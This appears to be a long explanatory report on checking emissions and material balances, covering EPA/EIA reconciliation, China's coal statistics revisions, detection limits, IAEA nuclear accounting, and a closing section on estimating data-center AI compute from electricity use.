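| Remove international bunkers | −100 |
| Remove emissions that EPA counts as industrial processes | −64 |
| Add US territories | +23 |
| Match EPA's figures for non-energy fuel use and stored carbon | +12 |
| Match EPA's figure for burned waste | +6 |
| Use the same data edition and divide gasoline and diesel between sectors in the same way | about 0 |
| **Total** | **−123** |

These adjustments reduce EIA's 4,939 million t to 4,816 million t for EPA, slightly more than the sectoral total in EPA's comparison. The two largest arise because EPA follows international reporting rules, which exclude fuel for international journeys from the national total and count emissions from coking coal in steelmaking under industrial processes. EIA counts both as energy emissions.

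The adjustments account for the whole difference but explain some parts of it better than others. For burned waste, EIA added the difference between the two agencies' estimates, and the agencies were still investigating its cause. For stored carbon, EIA replaced its own assumptions with EPA's, which doesn't show whose assumptions are right. According to EIA's overview of the work, neither agency plans to change its method because of the findings.

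### How independent the two approaches are

EPA quotes the IPCC manual's description of the reference approach as "a second independent estimate". This is only partly true. The US compares a supply figure built from production, trade and stocks with surveys of consumption, so different companies may supply the data. But both figures come from EIA's statistics, and many countries take both from one energy balance. Whether an error causes a gap depends on whether it affects both sides:

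| Error in the records | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| A survey of fuel users misses some factories | The reference figure is higher, so a gap appears |
| A port leaves a cargo of coal out of its import figures, but the user reports burning it | The sectoral figure is higher, so a gap appears |
| A mine and its customers all leave the same coal out | Both figures are too low, with no gap |
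| Both approaches use a carbon content that is too low | Both figures are too low, with no gap |
| A statistician calculates a missing stock change so that supply equals use | The gap is close to zero whatever the true figures are |

Coal missing from both sides of the comparison is the most serious problem for an inspector, because a country can then make a large error and still pass, as China's later revisions to its coal figures show. The comparison also cannot reveal a single plant that hides emissions, because the missing amount would be too small to notice in a national total.

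The UNFCCC tells countries to use the same calorific values and carbon contents in both approaches so that the comparison doesn't show unnecessary differences. This makes missing fuel easier to find, but the comparison no longer tests those values, so a country that used too low a carbon content for its coal would still pass.

Until 2000, Norway's statisticians calculated the change in crude oil stocks for the IEA data from production, trade and consumption. Any error in those figures therefore ended up in the stock change, and supply and use matched by definition. From 2000, they used monthly measurements at the oil terminals, so the crude oil balance could show a real mismatch. Rypdal expected some difference each year, for example from ships that loaded late, but thought it should average out over time.

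A gap that shrinks as statisticians revise their data is hard to interpret. EPA found that the gap tends to be largest for the latest two or three years and then shrinks as EIA updates its energy data. The statisticians may have found fuel that was missing from one series or adjusted one series to fit the other. To tell which, a reviewer would need to see what new records, if any, led to the revision.

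EPA also takes most of its energy consumption data from EIA, and EIA takes its emission factors from EPA. EIA says this doesn't bias either agency's emissions total, because the factors and the consumption data don't depend on each other. That is a good answer to the concern about circularity, but if EIA undercounts coal by 3 percent, both totals will be too low, and adjusting them for differences in coverage won't reveal the error.

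The small gap between the two US estimates suggests that shared errors matter. Ackerman and Sundquist cite EIA's view that US fossil-fuel emissions are generally accurate to within 5 percent, and that most of the uncertainty is systematic. Yet the two approaches usually agree to within about 1 percent. If the true error is close to 5 percent, most of it must affect both estimates equally.

### Bringing in reports from individual plants

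Emissions reports from individual plants can expose some of these shared errors, because they don't normally start from the national energy balance. The EU's 2018 regulation on energy and climate governance requires member countries to report, where relevant, how their national inventories compare with verified emissions from the EU's emissions trading system. They must also check the energy data in their inventories against the data they sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Reporting rules from 2014 required countries to explain differences above 2 percent in total apparent consumption between the two sets.

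The Eurostat check is good at finding a problem like Norway's, where a country uses different figures for different organizations, but it can't find coal that is missing from both sets. Comparing the inventory with plant reports is a better test, though what it can show depends on how many of a sector's plants the trading system covers.

If every refinery takes part in the emissions trading system, their combined emissions from burning fuel should match the inventory's figure for refineries. If only the large factories in a sector take part, their combined fuel use is a minimum for the whole sector. Suppose the national statistics list 10 million GJ of petroleum coke for a sector, but the plants in the trading system report burning 12 million GJ. Unless the plants overstated their use, the statistics are at least 2 million GJ too low. Burning 2 million GJ of petroleum coke produces about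 195,000 t of carbon dioxide.

The national total may still be right, because the statisticians may have assigned the fuel to another sector. An inspector has to check whether the total supply of petroleum coke covers the 12 million GJ and all other use. If it does, moving the fuel between sectors solves the problem. If it doesn't, some production or imports are probably missing too.

The UK compares plants' emissions-trading reports with its yearly digest of energy statistics. For refineries, the compilers of the national emissions inventory have raised the recorded use of fuel gas where the plants' reports showed higher emissions than the digest implied. For other industries, they can move fuel from one sector to another when the plant data show that the digest assigned it to the wrong one. These changes correct the fuel data used in the inventory, but the published energy statistics change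 only if the statisticians who produce them accept the correction.

The US also uses plant reports to adjust energy data. Ammonia producers use natural gas as a raw material for fertilizer, and EPA combines EIA's statistics with the producers' reports to estimate the resulting emissions. EIA notes that figures for non-energy fuel use based on reports from EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program can differ from those in its own statistics. If EPA ends most of the program, it will have fewer plant reports to help it find errors in the energy statistics.

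## Errors in the energy statistics, as with China's coal

China emits more carbon dioxide from coal than any other country, and for years its official statistics left out a large part of that coal. Analysts who relied on those statistics underestimated China's emissions by hundreds of millions of tonnes, even when their arithmetic was correct. Some cross-checks had shown that coal was missing, but they gave different estimates of how much.

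### Two official totals for the same coal

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes a national energy balance and one for each province. The provincial balances should add up to the national one. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated emissions from both sets for 1997 to 2010 with the sectoral approach. They used the same carbon contents and oxidation rates for both, so nearly all of any difference had to come from the recorded amounts of fuel.

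In 1997, the two totals differed by less than 1 percent. By 2010, they were 1.4 billion t apart, about as much as Japan emits in a year:

| 2010 | National balance | Sum of 30 provinces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 7,693 million t | 9,084 million t | 18% |
| Raw coal | 3,163 million t | 3,910 million t | 24% |
| Crude oil | 429 million t | 441 million t | 3% |
| Natural gas | 94 billion m³ | 112 billion m³ | 19% |

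Coal caused 71 percent of the gap in emissions. The bureau said the gap arose because regional and national figures used different factors to convert fuels into a standard energy unit. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing tonnes of coal, which need no conversion. The tonnages differed by 24 percent, so conversion factors couldn't be the main cause.

Coal-washing plants, which remove stone and dirt from raw coal, accounted for 37 percent of the 747-million-tonne difference in coal. Manufacturing accounted for another 37 percent and heating for 14 percent. Power stations accounted for only 2 percent, probably because they are large and keep better records than small factories.

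In a reply to a public inquiry, the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2023) said that it compiles national energy use mainly from supply data, while the provinces compile theirs mainly from consumption data. Comparing the national and provincial figures is therefore a little like comparing the reference and sectoral approaches.

### What the 2013 census added

Between economic censuses, China's statistics bureau collects energy data from large firms and samples smaller ones. A census tries to reach every business in industry and services. The third covered 2013, and the bureau said it had captured small and medium firms better, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum*. Some of the revised coal figures came out unannounced in May 2015, and the rest followed in an August yearbook.

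China's statistics bureau raised its figure for coal use in 2012 from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes, an increase of almost 17 percent, according to Space Daily's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes*. Buckley (2015), in *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks*, put the extra carbon dioxide at almost a billion tons a year. Measured by energy content rather than weight, the increase was smaller, at up to 14 percent for 2000 to 2013, according to EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015).

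In *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated emissions from the heat figures and found that the revision added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2013, or 11 percent, and 7.6 billion tonnes for 2000 to 2013. The figures for earlier years are less certain because the census collected data only for 2013, and the bureau corrected the other years by extrapolation.

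The national balance had contained a warning. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told NRDC, a US environmental group, about a line called "statistical error", which recorded how far coal supply exceeded known uses. It grew from 55 million t in 2009 to 274 million t in 2012, and was one reason the census looked more closely at energy. Combining these figures with the provincial total, which Korsbakken and colleagues put at 24 percent above the national one, gives four versions of the same year:

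| Coal in 2012 | Billion t |
|---|---|
| National consumption before the census | 3.53 |
| National supply before the census | about 3.80 |
| National consumption after the census | 4.12 |
| Sum of the provinces | about 4.38 |

Comparing supply with consumption would have revealed 0.27 billion t of missing coal, less than half of what the bureau later added. The other 0.32 billion t was probably missing from both the supply and the consumption figures, since the bureau also raised its production figures.

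After the revision, supply and recorded consumption for 2013 differed by only 0.1 percent. Korsbakken and colleagues found no official explanation for the size of the revisions, and statisticians may have adjusted one figure to fit the other. The close match alone is therefore weak evidence that the new total is right.

### More coal, but less carbon in each tonne

In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* (August 2015), Liu, Guan and colleagues argued that other researchers had overestimated China's emissions, even though the country burned more fuel than its national statistics showed. They measured fuel use by apparent consumption, and their total for 1997 to 2012 was 10 percent above the national statistics and 4 percent below the provincial ones.

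They also measured the coal. They analyzed 602 samples from the 100 largest mining areas, which produced 99 percent of China's coal, and compared the results with carbon data from 4,243 state-owned mines. Weighted by production, the samples differed from the IPCC default as follows:

| | IPCC default used by Liu and colleagues | Chinese samples |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per tonne | 28.2 GJ | 20.6 GJ |
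| Carbon per GJ | 25.8 kg | 26.3 kg |
| Share oxidized | 98% | 92% |
| Carbon released per tonne of coal | 0.713 t | 0.499 t |

Chinese coal differs from the default mainly in its heat per tonne, which is lower because the coal contains a lot of ash. Its carbon per GJ is close to the default, so an analyst who measured the heat per tonne and applied the default carbon per GJ would have avoided most of the error.

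Liu and colleagues describe their carbon factor as 40 percent below the default, but their measured value of 0.499 is 30 percent below the default of 0.713. Their figure may come from the reverse comparison, since the default is 43 percent above the measured value. Their default also uses the IPCC's heat value for coking coal. With the IPCC's value for bituminous coal, 25.8 GJ per tonne, the measured factor would be a little less than a quarter below the default.

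Their estimate for 2013 was 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 10.4 billion tonnes in EDGAR, a widely used international emissions database. They describe their estimate as 14 percent lower, but the difference is 12 percent of EDGAR's figure. About a fifth of the difference probably came from cement, for which they used new data on clinker, the ingredient whose production releases the carbon dioxide.

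The estimate was also lower than the inventory for 2005 that China had sent to the UN. Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?*, rejected the conclusion that this inventory was too high, citing errors in the calculation and comparison. Zhu worked at an institute of the government commission that had published the inventory, so he wasn't a neutral critic. But the inventory already used 0.518 t of carbon per tonne of coal, only 4 percent above the new measurement, so showing that the IPCC default was too high did little to show that the inventory was too high.

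The census revision weakened the claim further. Liu and colleagues used production data from before the revision and estimated 3.84 billion t of coal for 2013. The revised official figure was already 4.12 billion t for 2012, although part of the difference may come from coal used as a raw material, which Liu and colleagues excluded. Korsbakken and colleagues note that the revision raises emissions calculated with the same carbon factors.

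### How well the proposed causes fit

Unrecorded small mines and small users probably explain most of the coal that the national statistics missed. Guan and colleagues report that small firms produced 31 percent of China's coal in 2009. Many small mines and washing plants had reopened or moved after the government ordered them to close, and most small firms had no energy records or staff qualified to report them. In the provincial balances for 2009, coal consumption exceeded supply by 522 million tonnes, or 17 percent, as one would expect if factories reported using coal that mines hadn't reported producing.

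Liu and colleagues trusted the production figures because government-owned companies mined 97 percent of the coal in 2011 and kept good records. The bureau later raised those figures, which is a reason to doubt them. The census is the best evidence that the earlier figures missed coal at small firms, because the bureau found more coal when it surveyed those firms.

The bureau has offered double counting as an explanation. A company with sites in two provinces might report the same coal in both, which would make the provincial total too high. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in trade between provinces. Excluding foreign trade, the coal that provinces send each other should equal the coal they receive, but the totals differed by 0.37 billion t, or 21 percent of domestically traded coal. This proves that some provincial records were wrong, though unrecorded shipments could cause the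 same mismatch.

Before the census, the provincial coal total for 2012 was about 0.85 billion t higher than the national total. The revision raised the national total and closed 0.59 billion t of that gap. If the census found all the missing coal, double counting and exaggeration account for at most the remaining 0.26 billion t, or 30 percent of the original gap.

Political targets could push the figures in either direction. Local officials needed economic growth, so they had reason to overstate output and report enough energy use to match. The national government had promised to cut energy use per unit of economic output by 20 percent between 2006 and 2010, so it benefited from a low coal figure. In 2010, the provinces' economic output added up to 9 percent more than the national figure, and their coal production added up to 8 percent more. For steel, pig iron and cement, the difference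 was only 2 to 3 percent.

Guan and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that provinces overstated their energy figures. It could equally mean that steel and cement plants keep better records than small mines.

### Checks against power output, industry and satellites

Coal use should roughly follow the output of the industries that burn it. China's statistics bureau first reported that coal consumption, measured in tonnes, fell by 2.9 percent in 2014, while steel and cement production grew. Korsbakken and colleagues point out that these figures can both be right, because plants become more efficient and at least a quarter of the coal goes to other uses. But later data showed that the heat from coal was flat, and Korsbakken and colleagues estimated that total emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.8 percent.

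A similar conflict appeared for 2022. Official figures showed coal use rising by 3.3 percent, although coal-fired power rose by only 0.7 percent, steel output fell by 2 percent and cement output fell by 11 percent. *Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022* (Myllyvirta, 2023) used monthly data up to 2021 to estimate how much coal each industry needs for a given output, then applied the result to 2022 and found no growth in coal use. Emissions rose by 1.3 percent that year according to the official figures, but fell by 1 percent according to Myllyvirta's estimate.

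He calculated that switching from gas to coal could explain at most 1 percentage point of the difference in coal growth. Mines may also have been digging poorer coal to raise output quickly. If the bureau assumed too much heat per tonne in its preliminary figures, it overstated the energy used. A third possibility is that officials had underreported coal in 2020 and 2021, and the later statistics were correcting for it.

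Figures that China's National Bureau of Statistics published in 2026 fit the poorer-coal explanation. Coal's share of total energy use implies that the heat from coal grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, but the bureau reports that coal consumption grew by 3.5 percent a year. If the consumption figure counts tonnes, the average tonne gave about 5 percent less heat in 2025 than in 2020.

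Satellites that measure nitrogen oxides from burning fuel provide a more independent check. Liu and colleagues found that China's energy use grew by 9.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, against 8.8 percent in the national statistics, and that the satellite data fit the faster growth. But the amount of nitrogen oxides emitted per tonne of fuel changes over time, so these measurements can support a trend but can't show how many tonnes were burned.

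Later work found better agreement. In *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China*, apparent consumption differed from the revised official figures by −3 to +2 percent, though both estimates still relied on official statistics. Estimates for single provinces remain less certain. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) lists uncertainties of ±12.9 percent for Hainan and ±15.7 percent for Guizhou.

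Growth rates have been more reliable than totals. Korsbakken and colleagues found that revisions changed yearly growth in coal energy between 2001 and 2013 by an average of +0.38 percentage points, because the bureau usually raised the figures for neighboring years by similar amounts. The largest change was 4.9 points, so a small reported rise or fall in a single year can still be wrong.

### Later revisions and China's climate targets

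The fourth census led to a much smaller correction. *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts* (Guan, 2021) reports that the bureau's revision of its energy data for 2014 to 2017 raised estimates of national emissions by an average of 0.3 percent. The fifth census, for 2023, also collected energy data. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) used the census results and a new method for housing services to raise its estimate of 2023 economic output by 2.7 percent. If emissions are unchanged, this revision lowers carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 2.6 percent.

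China's main climate targets are percentage cuts in carbon intensity from 2005 levels. If a revision to the energy statistics raises reported emissions by a tenth in both 2005 and the target year, the percentage cut stays the same, but the country can emit a tenth more carbon dioxide and still meet its target. The revisions raised the 2005 baseline by 5.1 to 10.8 percent, according to *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts*.

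In 2026, China's government changed how it measures carbon intensity. Its yearly reports had added up to a 12.4 percent cut from 2020 to 2025, well short of the 18 percent target. The new five-year plan, published in March, gave the cut as 17.7 percent. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, calculated that the change halved the implied growth in emissions, from about 1,430 to 690 million tonnes.

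The new measure appears to add industrial processes such as cement-making and to leave out fuel used as a raw material. Myllyvirta estimated from production data that lower cement output reduced emissions by about 300 million t and extra carbon stored in products reduced them by about 100 million t, while plastic burning and metal production added about 60 million t. These changes bring the growth down to roughly 1,070 million t, leaving about 380 million t unexplained.

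The missing emissions may come from the chemical industry. When a plant makes the raw material for plastics from coal, only about 30 percent of the carbon stays in the product, so treating all of that coal as stored carbon would leave most of the emissions uncounted. Storage could explain the whole gap only if the carbon held in chemical products had risen by the equivalent of about 500 million t of carbon dioxide, but the reported output of major products accounts for only about 110 million t.

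The 380 million t figure is uncertain because Myllyvirta had to estimate some product output for 2024 and 2025, and because the government hasn't published the new definition. He proposes using mass balances of fuel and products to check the industry's reports. China's next transparency report to the UN, due by the end of 2026, should give more detail on the method.

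## How large an error a balance can detect

Two honestly kept records of the same emissions rarely match exactly, because every scale, stockpile survey and flow monitor has some error. A residual is evidence of a misstatement only if it is larger than these errors would normally produce.

### The limit for a single year

If two records have independent errors, the uncertainty of the difference between them is:

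uncertainty of the difference = √(first uncertainty² + second uncertainty²)

The combined uncertainty is smaller than the sum of the two because independent errors sometimes cancel. Suppose the example coal plant's fuel figure is accurate to ±2 percent and its stack monitor to ±5 percent, both at 95 percent confidence. The uncertainty of the difference is √(4 + 25), about 5.4 percent, or 0.25 million t of carbon dioxide a year. This is the detection limit, the smallest misstatement the check can distinguish from measurement error at that confidence.

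The less accurate record largely determines the limit. Perfect fuel records would lower it only to 5 percent, while a monitor accurate to ±2 percent would lower it to 2.8 percent.

If the operator understates the plant's emissions by 5 percent, or 0.23 million t, the residual will probably be between −10 and 0 percent. With accurate reporting, it will probably be between −5 and +5 percent, so a residual of −4 percent could easily occur in either case. With the understatement, the residual has only a 44 percent chance of exceeding the limit in a given year. A misstatement would have to be almost 10 percent to have a 95 percent chance of being caught.

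A residual beyond the limit doesn't show which record is wrong, and both may be. *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2006 manual, makes the same point about models that disagree.

The limit is also only as reliable as the uncertainties used to calculate it. According to the GHG Management Institute's *Uncertainty*, direct measurements at large plants should be accurate to roughly ±3 percent under IPCC guidance. That figure would reduce the example plant's limit to 3.6 percent. But in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, most plants had two records that differed by up to about 10.8 percent. An inspector who used a 3.6 percent limit at those plants would question many honest operators.

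### What more years of data add

Random errors in different years partly cancel. If they are independent, the uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of years. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, which is error that stays in the same direction. *Uncertainties*, the revised IPCC chapter by Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), lists instrument error, unrepresentative data and missing processes as causes of bias.

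The table compares two versions of the example plant. In the first, all of the ±5.4 percent is random. In the second, a constant bias of unknown size and direction accounts for ±3 percent, and the rest is random.

| Years averaged | Limit if all error is random | Limit with a constant bias of up to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 3.3% |

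In both versions, an operator who understates emissions by 5 percent every year will probably be above the limit after five years. In the second version, an operator who understates them by 2 percent will not be above the limit on average, however long the inspector waits.

Dividing the year into months may not lower the detection limit. A flow error can last from one audit to the next, so treating the months as 12 independent tests would make the limit look much smaller than it is. The GHG Management Institute warns that the standard method of combining uncertainties can't easily handle errors that are correlated over time.

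When an inspector adds up several years, the error from coal stocks shrinks faster, as a share of total coal, than other random errors. One year's closing heap is the next year's opening heap, so every survey except the first and last cancels in the sum. If the error is 10 percent per heap, as assumed earlier, the two remaining surveys contribute an error of about 25,000 t of coal, which is 1.2 percent of one year's coal and 0.12 percent of ten years' coal.

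The IPCC advises correcting for a bias of known size before estimating the random error. If the size is unknown but constant, the inspector can remove the bias by comparing the plant's residual this year with its average in earlier years. In the second version of the example plant, comparing one year with the average of the previous five would reveal a change of about 4.9 percent. This method detects cheating only if it started recently, because hiding 5 percent every year looks exactly like a constant bias.

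### Why a good total can contain bad reports

Adding plants together makes the total more accurate in percentage terms but less accurate in tonnes. If 100 plants like the example have independent errors of ±5.4 percent each, the error in their total is only ±0.54 percent, but that is 2.5 million t, ten times the limit for a single plant. The total would easily reveal a 5 percent underreport by all 100 plants, which adds up to 23 million t, but the same underreport by one plant is only 0.23 million t, too little to detect.

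For a country that emits 5 billion t a year, about as much as the US emits from fuel, an error of 1 percent is 50 million t. About eleven of the example plants could hide all their emissions within that error, or 215 could each hide 5 percent. Inspectors can therefore use national statistics to test whether a whole industry is underreporting, but they need plant records to find out who is responsible.

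A total can also be right because errors offset each other, as happened in the national fuel figures for New Zealand and the US. This can happen within one plant's report too. Suppose the example plant's operator leaves out 100,000 t of coal, which lowers reported emissions by 4.9 percent, and also uses gross heat instead of net heat, which raises them by 5 percent. The residual is then −0.1 percent. If the operator later corrects only the heat figure, the residual drops to about −5 percent, even though the report contains fewer errors.

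Errors that two records share are the hardest to find, because comparing the records can't reveal them, however large they are. Each record contains the true emissions plus some error. Subtracting one record from the other removes the true emissions and any error that appears in both. For example, if both records rely on one conveyor scale that reads 30 percent low, they will still match.

Records can also match too closely. With a random uncertainty of ±5.4 percent, two independent figures should differ by more than 1 percent in about seven years out of ten. The chance that they would stay within 1 percent for five years in a row is only about 1 in 500. An inspector who sees such a run should ask whether someone copied one figure from the other or adjusted it to fit.

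### How nuclear inspectors set an alarm level

Nuclear inspectors have developed this kind of test in more detail, because they look for thefts that are small compared with the amount of material a plant handles. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At the end of each accounting period, a plant's operator measures its stock and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* gives the equation, here in words:

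MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The coal plant's fuel equation has the same four terms, and its result is the coal burned. At a nuclear plant, the operator records any material used up in a reactor as a removal, so the result should be zero apart from measurement error. For example, a uranium fuel factory might start with 500 kg, receive 2,000 kg, ship 1,950 kg and find 545 kg at the end, which leaves 5 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF).

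At a site that handles only countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, any nonzero MUF (material unaccounted for) needs an investigation. A factory that handles powder, liquid or gas will normally have some MUF because it can't measure these materials exactly. The MUF can be negative, as if the factory had gained uranium.

To judge whether 5 kg is a lot, inspectors combine the measurement errors in the four terms into the standard deviation of MUF, written σMUF. In the 1970s, the IAEA set expected values for σMUF of 0.3 percent at uranium fuel factories and 1 percent at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. If the factory's σMUF is 0.3 percent of the 2,000 kg it received, or 6 kg, a MUF of 5 kg is within the normal range of measurement error.

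Inspectors start from the assumption that nothing is missing and typically reject it if MUF is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. If errors follow a bell curve, a level of two standard deviations gives a false alarm in about 4.6 percent of honest balances, and a level of three gives one in about 0.3 percent. The IAEA generally chooses a low false alarm rate, such as 1 percent, because every alarm leads to an investigation. But a higher alarm level also makes it easier to miss a real diversion. The same choice at the example coal plant would have these effects:

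| Alarm level | Residual that triggers it | False alarms per 1,000 honest balances | Chance of catching a 5% misstatement | Chance of catching a 10% misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 5.4% | 46 | 44% | 96% |
| 2.6 standard deviations | 6.9% | 10 | 24% | 87% |
| 3 standard deviations | 8.1% | 3 | 13% | 76% |

For a single balance, only better measurements can reduce both false alarms and missed misstatements. An operator might benefit from measuring badly, since a large σMUF makes it easier to hide a loss. The IAEA guards against this by comparing each plant's σMUF with the expected value for that type of plant. The EU's accuracy tiers guard against the same problem for coal and gas.

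Even good measurements at a very large plant may not reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Suppose a plant extracts 8 t of plutonium a year with a σMUF of 1 percent, or 80 kg. Losing 8 kg would shift MUF by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would hardly raise the chance of an alarm. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and its own measurements.

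Adding up MUF over several periods can reveal slow theft. If someone steals half a standard deviation of material each period, and the errors are random and independent, the total loss reaches two standard deviations of the combined error after 16 periods. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* claims that even biases behave like random errors over long enough periods. This is plausible if the plant regularly recalibrates or replaces its instruments. But the IAEA also allows for biases that last the entire time under study, and those don't average out.

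### Losses that the books don't show

The IAEA distinguishes two ways to hide a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the thief lets the loss appear in the accounts and hopes it looks like measurement error. In "diversion into D", the thief leaves the records unchanged, so they list material that is no longer there. If a drum listed at 100 kg now holds 95 kg, the operator's books still balance, and only an inspector who measures the drum will find the missing 5 kg. D is the difference between the operator's and the inspector's figures, which the inspector estimates for the whole plant by measuring a sample of items.

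A coal plant's books also balance if it deletes purchases from its ledger. A false resale is more like what the IAEA calls a "MUF tuner", an unverified entry, such as a transfer to waste, that someone uses to bring material unaccounted for (MUF) to the desired value.

Nuclear inspectors also have better evidence about measurement errors than Quick had for coal scales and heap surveys. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the agency has over 30 years of data pairing countries' declared values with inspectors' measurements, which it uses to estimate random and systematic errors separately. The estimates don't cover mistakes such as mistyped numbers, which could also cause an alarm.

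### When an error is material

Emissions verifiers use a materiality threshold, the size above which an error could affect decisions based on the report. Regulators base this threshold on how much an error matters, whereas a detection limit depends on the records' accuracy. The example plant's threshold under the EU rules, 93,000 t of carbon dioxide, is well below the balance's detection limit of 250,000 t. An error of 150,000 t would be material, but comparing the fuel records with the stack monitor would miss it about four times out of five.

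Other errors are easy to prove but too small to be material. If a clerk enters a 5,000 t coal delivery twice, the invoices will show the mistake, but it adds only about 11,000 t of carbon dioxide, or 0.2 percent. Ten such mistakes together would be material. The EU rules don't count the permitted uncertainty of a scale or meter as a misstatement, so a plant's report can be 1 percent off because of its scale and still count as correct.

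Verifiers can find material errors below the balance's detection limit by checking individual deliveries. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check:

items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here, N is the total number of items, D is the smallest number the operator would have to falsify, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose the example plant receives its 2 million t of coal in 400 trains of 5,000 t each. To hide 2 percent of the coal it burns, or 41,000 t, the operator must leave at least nine trains out of its log. A verifier who picks 114 trains at random from the railway's list and looks for each one in the log has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omission. If the operator hid 5 percent, checking 54 trains would give the same chance. This method requires a complete list from the railway.

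## Estimating compute from electricity use

An electricity meter can be as accurate as a coal scale, but converting kilowatt-hours to compute is much harder than converting coal to carbon dioxide. A data center that averages 100 MW could have the computing capacity of anywhere from 65,000 to almost 600,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, depending on which chips it uses and how heavily it uses them. An inspector who knows the chips and has meters in the right places can narrow the estimate to within about 10 percent.

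### What a company could declare

A company could declare several different quantities, and an electricity meter tests some much better than others:

| Declared quantity | Example | What the meter can test |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 65,000 H100s | Whether those chips could have used that much power |
| Capacity | 65,000 H100-equivalents | The same, but only if the chip type is known |
| Operations performed | 2 × 10²⁷ in a year | Whether the energy was enough for that many |
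| Purpose | 20% training, 80% inference | Very little |

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. The unit measures capacity rather than use, so a site with 65,000 H100-equivalents might perform no operations in a given week.

Training is the computing that creates a model, and inference is the computing that runs it for users. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its compute for inference but actually uses the whole site for one large training run. The site's yearly electricity use could be the same either way.

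China may already use electricity meters to check declared compute capacity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that the country's statistics add up the theoretical peak performance of chips, with random checks of electricity and network traffic meters. They argue that peak performance overstates what users get, though they work for a company promoting its own unit of compute.

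### From site power to chips

The first conversion estimates how many chips a site has:

chips = average site power / (PUE × average power per installed chip)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses account for most of the difference. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors, memory and fans.

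Suppose a site averages 100 MW over a year at a PUE of 1.2, so its computing equipment uses 83.3 MW. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW per chip. If every server ran at that maximum all year, the site would have about 65,000 chips. If the servers averaged 60 percent of that maximum, the site would have about 109,000.

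Newer chips change the estimate much more. According to NVIDIA, a 100 MW site built with its current Vera Rubin system has 40,000 Rubin chips, with a combined peak of 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. An H100's peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so the site would have about 354,000 H100-equivalents.

| Equipment at the 100 MW site | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers at maximum power | 65,000 | 65,000 |
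| H100 servers averaging 60% of maximum | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| Rubin chips, using NVIDIA's figure for a 100 MW site | 40,000 | 354,000 |
| Rubin chips averaging 60% of that power | 67,000 | 590,000 |

The utility would bill the site for 876 million kilowatt-hours in every case. The Rubin figures are rougher than the H100 figures because NVIDIA doesn't state a PUE and gives a planned site's size rather than a measured average.

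A company could therefore install 40,000 Rubin chips and declare 65,000 H100s. The declaration would be consistent with its metered electricity use but would understate its computing capacity by more than 80 percent. A coal plant could understate its emissions by far less if it misreported the carbon content of its coal.

A site's ratio of compute to power also changes when it gets new chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this data center had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment in September 2026. Epoch AI expects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. An inspector who applied the 2026 ratio to 395 MW would expect only about 332,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates already include assumptions about chip efficiency, so they illustrate the problem but aren't independent evidence of its size.

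Treating every chip as an H100 is already a poor approximation for the industry. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than 10 percent of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The article puts the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, needing over 10 gigawatts. Dividing 10 gigawatts by an H100 server's maximum power per chip gives fewer than 8 million H100s.

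### From energy to operations

The second conversion estimates how much computing the chips did:

operations = computing energy × operations per joule at the achieved utilization

In the example, 83.3 MW for a year is 2.63 × 10¹⁵ joules. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server with eight H100s averages 7.3 kW during training. That is about 910 watts per chip. Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum computing rate that it achieves over a period. If the chips run at 40 percent utilization, measured against their 8-bit peak, they perform about 8.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, or 2.3 × 10²⁷ in the year. At 20 percent utilization and the same power, they would perform half as many.

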